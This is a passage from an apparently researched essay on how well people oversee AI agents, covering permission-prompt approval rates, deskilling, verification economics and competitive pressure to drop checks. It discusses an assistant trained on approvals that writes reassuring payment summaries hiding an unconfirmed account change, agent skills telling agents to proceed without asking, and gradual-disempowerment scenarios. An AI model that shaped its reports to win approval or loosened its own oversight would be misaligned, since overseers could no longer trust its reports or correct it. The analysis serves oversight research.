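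People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an employer learns little by asking overseers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

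Habit can't explain most of this, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and nobody did more than six tasks. People didn't know what to test. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. So any loss of skill would also make people worse overseers.

One result does resemble complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the group with the intervening task had only six people.

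### Following the agent's path

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied what people notice when they watch an agent use websites. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. Every task used a mock website with one dark pattern, and participants didn't know the study was about dark patterns.

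Participants were slightly less likely to notice dark patterns when overseeing the agent than when working alone. Asked afterwards, they said they hadn't noticed any 66% of the time after overseeing the agent, compared with 59% after working alone. While overseeing, they tended to look only where the agent went. One participant said of the products it hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Many also had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

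Yet they fell for fewer of the tricks. The avoidance rates in the paper are higher with oversight for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equal for four and lower for two, although its text says that 14 improved. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%. Participants often ended a task without having spotted the manipulation, because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping was easy in the study because they were watching recorded videos and didn't need the shopping. The office manager would leave bills unpaid if she stopped the assistant whenever it surprised her.

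When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the request. Each person oversaw only eight tasks, so confirming had little time to become routine, which may explain why this result differs from the Claude Code one.

### Could a 97% approval rate be correct?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if nearly all requests are safe, a careful person should approve nearly all of them. Users also reject whole plans much more often than they reject individual prompts, so they aren't clicking "yes" to everything.

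Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect overseer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 9,990, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Real users refuse 3%, or about 300. If they catch dangerous prompts at the testers' rate of 13.6%, only one or two of those refusals stop a dangerous action, and about nine dangerous actions get through. The other refusals block safe actions, though some are sensible because a safe action may not be what the user wanted.

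The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous prompts get through. Two managers who each refuse 300 of 10,000 prompts both have an approval rate of 97%, even if one refused all 10 dangerous prompts and the other approved all 10.

Even a low catch rate is arguably reasonable when little is at stake. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, reading every prompt for a minute takes 167 hours. That isn't worth it if the worst outcome is losing a spreadsheet column that takes a minute to restore. But if each dangerous prompt would lose the firm €8,400, catching all 10 would save €84,000, or about €500 per hour of reading. People do seem to consider the stakes somewhat. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 36% often approved internet access and connections to other tools without close review, while a smaller but still worrying 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

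To find out whether the 97% reflects judgment or habit, researchers would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous prompts in people's ordinary work, about as rarely as real ones occur, and measure how often people refuse them. They would also have to measure how often the same people refuse safe prompts that look similar, because someone who refuses everything would catch every dangerous prompt. The gap between the two refusal rates would show whether people are telling dangerous prompts from safe ones.

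Anthropic's study reports how often its testers refused dangerous prompts, but not how often they refused safe ones. If they refused 3% of safe prompts, which is the rate at which users in general refuse prompts, then they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. After 50 prompts, when they caught only 5% of the dangerous ones, they would barely have been distinguishing dangerous prompts from safe ones.

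*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports results from a simulation. In one condition, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time. Players of Wauters's game caught about two in three threats, but only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

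In both cases more than a third of the requests were bad, and Wauters's players knew that threats were coming. People caught more under those conditions than when they met one dangerous prompt in a long session, as the research on rare targets predicts. But the tasks and the people also differed, and many of Yan's unwanted actions were as mild as buying $12 travel insurance. An experiment to measure how much rarity matters would have to give similar people the same kinds of prompts and vary only the share that are dangerous.

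## How relying on an assistant weakens the skill to check it

An overseer who reads every prompt still has to recognise the bad ones. The office manager can check invoices because she processed them by hand for years before the joinery had an assistant. The assistant now does that work, so she gets little practice, and she needs the skill mainly when the assistant has made a mistake.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in process plants and aircraft. Automation handles normal running, and the operator steps in when something goes wrong. Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need, so an experienced operator who only monitors a machine may become inexperienced again. But by the time the operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the plant, and the operator needs more skill than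 usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Lost skills, missing skills and lost track

People who rely on a machine can lose a skill they once had, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling. They can also fail to acquire the skill in the first place. The office manager might lose her ability to spot a forged invoice at a glance, while a new colleague who has only ever approved the assistant's payments would never have developed it. Bainbridge worried about such newcomers because the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who had skills that later generations wouldn't. Lessons alone wouldn't give newcomers those skills, because they develop through use and feedback.

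Even a fully skilled person can lose track of the current situation, and it may take only a morning. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that picture. The manager knew what the firm had ordered and what was in dispute when she dealt with the timber merchant's emails herself, but now she has to work it out from a prompt.

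People who have lost a skill can regain it through practice, and beginners also need teaching. Skilled people who have lost track of the work mostly need time and information to catch up. Researchers often can't tell these problems apart in experiments, because they usually test how well people work without the AI, and a low score could reflect any of the three problems or low effort.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

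The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the unaided work of 19 endoscopists before and after four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, on days without the software, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

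One of the published criticisms summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is that the average number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly. This is weaker than it sounds, because the average did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and those are more dangerous.

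A more serious problem is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme partway through the study, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' skill may have declined by more than the software could make up for. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

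If the doctors did get worse, it may not be because they lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software are less motivated and less focused without it. To dismiss a different explanation, they also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months, which makes forgetting an unlikely explanation too.

In a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages in the table aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

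| | Before AI | With AI on | AI off, but in use on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using the software than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI for some of their work and fading once they stop.

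That is plausible, but their study isn't a strong test of it. The software made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a lasting fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, also found that unaided detection did not decline, but it too couldn't separate the effect of AI from ordinary improvement over time.

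### Developers who learned with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial in which 52 software developers attempted two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

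The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. This is a concern for oversight because an overseer needs this skill more than the ability to write code. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the trial, suggests that the developers without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask questions.

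The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial shows that people learned less in one session, but not whether they would have caught up later. In an older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an AI code generator did slightly better than the others a week later, but the difference wasn't significant. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, but the study compared only six doctors and relied on past records.

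Much of the other research also covers short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Neither result shows lasting damage. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking at a single point in time, which doesn't establish that anyone's skills declined.

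*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed more of a practice style that the study associates with AI improved more slowly, but the study found no such link among users who had qualified for elite competitions. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, and because it measured rates of improvement, even the slower group may have been getting better.

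### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person approves the agent's work but gets little practice doing it, so their judgement gets worse. A more capable agent leaves them even less to do.

Handing over the work takes away practice, but careful checking may give some of it back. The manager practises a useful skill whenever she compares an account number with the firm's records, and the two developers who questioned the AI's code had the highest scores in the trial. The slogan therefore slightly overstates the evidence, and it would be more accurate to say that careless oversight does nothing to maintain the overseer's skill.

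Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers train language models partly on people's reactions to their output. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. People then look even less closely at what they approve, so their approvals become even weaker evidence of good work.

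An assistant trained to get approvals would learn to write payment requests such as "Bank details updated, invoice matched, ready to pay" rather than "The account number has changed and I couldn't confirm the new one". The second is far more useful to the joinery's manager, but it makes her stop and phone someone.

Some links in this loop have more support than others. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits the idea that tired people approve more, although the study compared different people. Evidence also suggests that users like some of the behaviour that weakens their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs or with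 value judgments that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude what to say to a partner and apparently sent its words unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

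This fits the feedback loop fairly well, because people also approve an action before they can regret it. The manager clicked "approve" on the €8,400 payment weeks before the real merchant asked for the money. However, the study covered consumer chats, where the risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, and nobody in it was approving an agent's actions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reward such behaviour. A preference model predicts which answers people will like, and developers use its scores to train assistants. The researchers had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts and had a preference model choose the best. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share among its choices should have risen as it got more answers to choose from. The share barely changed, so this model didn't favour disempowering answers,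 but it didn't discourage them either.

Nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any developer trains on clicks in permission prompts. They mention that developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems in place of human feedback, and they see this shift as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But the shift also means that tired approvals may influence training less than the loop would require.

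### Unaided work, rotation and retraining

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and retrain from time to time.

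*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes American rules that already require practice in some industries. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the job.

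The evidence for such rules is suggestive. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well pilots landed by hand than total experience was. But pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, and Gan and Gan found no study that isolates the effect of practice on people's later ability to detect errors. In 2016, government auditors also found that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, could not determine how often pilots did it.

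The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that rotation preserves skill. After the clinics introduced the software, the endoscopists still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. The Norwegian results hint that longer stretches without AI might work better, but nobody has compared the two schedules.

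The manager of a joinery could start by processing all the invoices herself one morning a month, with the assistant switched off. That would also help her keep track of current orders and disputes. An ordinary morning's invoices probably won't include a forgery, so someone would have to add a few fakes for her to find. Bainbridge warned that trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. One such strategy for payments is to phone the supplier on a known number whenever any account details change.

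Someone who never had the skill has no earlier practice to restore. New staff might process invoices by hand for their first few months, before they approve any that the assistant has processed. That only works if the firm still hires beginners, which it may have less reason to do once it has an assistant.

### Skills that nobody needs to keep

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the person to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. These are reasons to think adapting may be harder this time, but not that it will fail. The studies of AI assistants so far are too short to show whether people adapt.

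Another objection is that losing a skill is often fine. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but have GPS, because they can still understand the world and act on their values. Similarly, the manager doesn't need to stay quick at typing invoices into a spreadsheet, but she must know what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like to judge the assistant's requests.

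Gan and Gan show how an organisation could sensibly let even a useful skill fade. In their model, a firm uses both staff and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping the staff in practice. With a better checker, extra staff skill adds less while the checker is working, so the firm pays for less practice. With the best checker in their example, the firm catches 99.3% of errors on normal days and provides no routine practice. When that checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5%. With the worst checker, the firm catches 86.8% on normal days, but its staff catch 75% when the checker fails. The figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they show why good results on normal days are a poor guide to how well staff would cope alone.

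Promising to retrain people once something goes wrong doesn't solve this, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training only starts to help in the fourth month. Their skill shrinks three times before then, so to avoid falling below the minimum they need to start with at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum.

A firm whose staff have already lost the skill can still catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who catch 21.5% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate catch 50.6% when they raise that rate to 20%. The manager would then phone suppliers about one in five legitimate payments instead of one in twenty.

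## How cost and competition reduce oversight

An overseer needs time to practise, phone suppliers and read each payment prompt without interruption, and somebody has to pay for that time. An assistant makes the work much faster, so checking it starts to look expensive by comparison.

Suppose a task takes one person 60 minutes and a colleague takes another 15 to review it. Review is 20% of the total time, and a firm that dropped it would finish 25% more tasks in the same hours. Now suppose an assistant does the task in one minute. The review still takes 15 minutes, so it makes up 94% of the total. A firm that dropped it would finish 16 tasks in the time a rival that kept it would take to finish one.

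Any further gain in speed goes almost entirely to the firm that has stopped checking. If the next model does the task in six seconds instead of a minute, that firm gets ten times as much done, while the careful firm's total falls from 16 minutes to 15.1 and it gets 6% more done. Running several assistants at once doesn't help the careful firm much, because its reviewer still can't check more than four tasks an hour. With the current model, reviewing one task in ten would bring the average down to 2.5 minutes, but the other nine would go unchecked.

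This illustration is based on the number of tasks and leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the joinery's office manager costs €40 an hour, so each review costs €10. A missed mistake costs €8,400, and she catches 60% of them. Reviewing pays for itself if at least one task in about 500 contains such a mistake. If the assistant is more reliable than that, the reviews cost more than they save, and the firm has a sensible reason to stop checking, even though each missed mistake still costs €8,400.

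### Work that is cheap to do and expensive to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a whole economy around this problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) They compare two costs for every task.

The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version of the model, this cost is the task's difficulty divided by the scale of computing, so a tenfold increase in scale cuts the cost of every task to a tenth. Firms automate a task once this cost drops below a person's wage.

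The cost to verify the result changes more slowly:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn how something turned out. A computer rejects some programming errors within milliseconds, but an investment may take years to fail. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often judge work before the outcome is known, but experts also charge more. An expert who works twice as fast as a beginner for three times the hourly wage costs 50% more per check.

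A firm checks a task only if checking costs no more than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. The wage and the budget divide all work into four zones. The zone names in the table are from Catalini and colleagues, but the examples and task counts (out of 100) are invented.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example at a joinery | Tasks today | Tasks with a better model |
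|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices to orders | 30 | 45 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Pricing a ten-year maintenance contract | 10 | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fitting a staircase | 20 | 5 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a business partner | 40 | 15 |

The "verifiable share", the share of tasks that are both cheaper to automate and affordable to check, rises here from 30% to 45%. The "measurability gap" is the share that are cheaper to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. It rises from −10 percentage points (40 − 50) to 30 (80 − 50).

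The gap can be misleading, since it is negative today even though ten tasks are already in the runaway zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the size of that zone as the source of danger. With the better model in the example, the amount of automated work that people can afford to check grows by half, but the amount they can't afford to check grows to three and a half times its former size.

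### Why skipping the check can be profitable

The model's central worry is work that looks successful and isn't, such as software that passes its tests but contains a hidden weakness. The amount of harm depends on how much work agents do, how much of it goes unchecked, and how far the agents have drifted from what people want:

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent work

Alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely agents follow human intent. The verifiable share here is the percentage of tasks given to agents that people can check. If agents do 1,000 tasks and the verifiable share is 56%, people can't check 440 of them. With an alignment of 0.9, the harm from those 440 tasks is equivalent to 44 bad tasks.

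A firm that wants to maximise profit will increase its spending on checks until the last euro saves it only one euro. Suppose the firm bears a fifth of the harm, and its customers and other people bear the rest. When it stops, another euro of checking would still prevent almost five euros of harm, but it would save the firm less than one euro. If the firm bears none of the harm, it spends as little as it can. This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment "privately rational", and a firm may choose it even when it understands the risk perfectly well.

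Firms check AI work too little partly because some of the benefit goes to their rivals, who can also use the tools and safety knowledge that the checks produce. Buyers also can't easily tell checked work from unchecked work, so they won't pay extra for checking, and careful sellers lose business to cheaper ones.

The forged invoice doesn't quite fit this explanation. The joinery lost the €8,400 itself, so it had a strong financial reason to check. But the assistant's developer, which decided whether the payment prompt would show that the account number had changed, lost nothing. In cases like this, the developer has too little incentive to make checking easy.

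### The missing junior loop

Automation can also make checking more expensive by reducing the number of people who know how to do it. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which a firm that automates routine work no longer trains beginners to become reviewers.

In a simplified model, people gain experience from hands-on work and simulated practice, and lose a fixed proportion of it each year. Long-run experience equals yearly work and practice divided by the rate of loss. If work and practice fall by half, experience eventually halves too, and at the same wage each check costs twice as much. If people lose 10% of their experience a year, it takes about seven years to fall halfway to its new level, so a firm could save money on junior staff for years before it noticed a shortage of reviewers.

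Some evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and co-authors (2025), cited by Catalini and colleagues, found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work rather than supporting it. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own hiring has also included a smaller share of junior technical positions.

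Even the juniors a firm does hire may learn less from their colleagues. In Anthropic's earlier research on its own staff, one person said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." None of this shows that reviewers have become worse at their jobs, and it would take years to find out whether they have.

Experts face a related problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data that helps the next model do the work without the expert. Refusing to help achieves little, because another expert will usually do it for pay.

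### Assumptions behind the model

The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that computing keeps making automation cheaper while the cost of checking still depends on human time. Catalini and colleagues didn't estimate either cost from data. They also treat wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given in the core model, although a firm that had just lost a lot of money to an unchecked mistake would probably raise its verification budget.

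The model's use of feedback time is also debatable. The joinery took weeks to learn that it had paid a fraudster, but a phone call to the merchant would have revealed the problem in minutes. If many mistakes that emerge slowly have a quick test like this, the runaway zone is smaller than it looks. The model can represent such tests as shorter feedback times, but then the outcome depends on how fast people invent them.

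The model also assumes that unchecked agent work adds nothing to useful output, but a correct price list is just as useful to the joinery if nobody has checked it. Some of the model's pessimism therefore comes from this assumption.

The simplified equation for experience also leaves out time spent checking, although the example of the two developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who questioned the AI's code suggests that reviewers learn from it. Finally, under the model's assumption that AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the agents they check, firms can't safely solve the problem by automating the review.

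### Small steps and faster competitors

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument without equations in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they actually care about. For example, a police force could reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As institutions come to rely on such measures, people gradually lose the ability to notice the difference and correct it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" because there is no single disaster that would make people stop.

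Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts more emphasis on competition. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI sets the pace, everyone needs more of it to keep up, and switching it off eventually becomes too expensive. They expect people to lose control through "small, apparently sensible decisions, each justified by time saved or costs reduced".

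*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends the argument to governments and culture. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to take some account of what people want. If AI can replace people in these roles, that pressure weakens. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for instance if companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence the law.

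At the joinery, the small steps might begin in January, when the manager stops approving inbox searches, which have never caused a problem. In March she lets the assistant edit files without asking, and in June she does the same for payments under €500. In September she exempts all payments to existing suppliers, because she has approved every one of them since spring. When the email with fake bank details for the timber merchant arrives in October, the assistant can send money to that account without her approval.

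Each of these decisions was reasonable given what had happened so far, but the joinery's competitors didn't force her to make them. The joinery sells staircases, and if office work is 5% of its costs, halving that work saves only 2.5%. A rival that checks nothing can't undercut it by much. Competition puts far more pressure on a bookkeeping firm or software company, where the assistant's work may be most of the product. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this pressure as nearly irresistible, but they don't measure how often it has driven out a firm that checked its work.

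Organisations without competitors can put the same pressure on reviewers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) discusses government agencies, where productivity targets and a shortage of time can turn careful review into routine acceptance. Officials who question the system's output fall behind on their targets. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports finding that systems which gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors.

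### What users and companies are doing

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with every permission check off. Users also loosen oversight by writing rules that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

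Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. Also, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures show that people loosen their permissions, but not why. Some may have been working on a disposable copy of their files, where the checks protected little. The figures come from Anthropic's announcement that auto mode, which ignores the broadest of these rules, would become the default.

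The same announcement reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more sets of code changes, which gives a rough idea of how much time is at stake. This is much smaller than the sixteenfold gain in the review-time calculation, partly because permission prompts are only one of the checks on code. People who chose auto mode may also have been more productive already.

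The instructions that people write for agents are another source of evidence. An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (October 2026), Sanko and Tian analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. They found that 5.8% of the skills contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking, while 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it.

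Sanko and Tian also looked at individual lines that contained phrases associated with oversight. After removing duplicates and limiting how many came from any one repository, they found that 13.3% loosened oversight, 36.4% tightened it, and the rest did neither. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally. The percentages for whole skills come from an automated classifier that missed about four in ten loosening instructions in a test, so the true figure is probably higher than 5.8%. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether loosening is becoming more common. But people probably wouldn't write so many instructions that add oversight if competition were simply eliminating it.

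At Anthropic, agents produce more than people can read. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring groups of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

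Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, but Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee. If managers treat agents' waiting time as waste, they will press people to answer agents faster, whether or not the extra output is worth having.

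### Making unchecked work more expensive

Firms have more reason to check if they have to pay for the harm they cause. In Catalini and colleagues' model, greater liability raises how much a firm will spend on verification. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm stops when another euro of checking prevents only five euros of harm, while a firm that bears all of it continues until another euro prevents only one.

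Liability works less well if nobody can trace the harm to the firm, or if the firm can't afford to pay. Insurance can help with the second problem. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to start guaranteeing results and compensating customers if an agent fails. This would give the companies a strong reason to find failures before they have to pay for them.

An insurer could also set conditions, such as refusing to cover a payment to a new account unless somebody had phoned the supplier. Without such conditions, insured companies might check agents' work less carefully, because someone else would bear the loss. To set a fair price, insurers would need to know how often agents fail, so Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and records that an outsider can audit. They also warn that only a few large companies may be able to take on the risk, leaving everyone else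 with work that nobody guarantees. They offer no evidence that liability or insurance has yet increased checking.

Reputation depends on customers being able to tell careful firms from careless ones. Companies could help by publishing figures on oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures for AI developers, including how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures. Publishing figures may work for a few closely watched AI companies, but customers of an ordinary business, such as a joinery, are unlikely to ask who checks its invoices.

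Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of checking by requiring it of everyone. If every firm had to spend 15 minutes reviewing each task, none would lose business by doing so. But if the rule requires only a recorded approval, a careless firm could spend ten seconds on each review. If the AI takes a minute per task, that firm would finish almost 14 times as many tasks as a firm that reviews each one for 15 minutes. Both firms' logs would look the same, so a regulator would have to test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

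### Cheaper checks and checks that caught little

AI can also make checking faster. If the assistant displayed the old and new account numbers side by side, with the email that the new one came from, the manager might need three minutes instead of 15. Dropping the review would then let her firm finish four times as many tasks rather than 16 times as many. For review to take 20% of the total time, as it originally did, she would have to do it in 15 seconds, which is realistic for comparing two numbers but not for pricing a long contract.

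Some work is easy to check no matter how hard it was to produce. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found them. For such work, assistants can become more capable without widening the gap between what they can do and what people can check. An automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode costs even less, and Anthropic no longer charges users for running it, but it may miss some of the same problems the agent misses.

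Dropping a check also does little damage if the check rarely worked. If the office manager caught only 5% of mistakes, the rate Anthropic's paid testers managed late in long sessions, her €10 review would pay for itself only if at least one task in 42 contained an €8,400 mistake, compared with about one in 500 if she caught 60%. The firm could reasonably drop the review, although it might do better to find out why she misses so many mistakes.

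Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

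Removing useless checks frees time for better ones. If the manager stopped approving 200 inbox searches at 15 seconds each, she would save 50 minutes, enough to phone several suppliers about their bank details. But her employer has to let her use the time that way. If she is judged by the number of invoices she processes, she will probably spend the time processing more of them.

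## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Each approval prompt takes up some of the office manager's limited attention, so whoever configures the prompts needs a way to decide which actions are worth an interruption.

### A rule for when to ask

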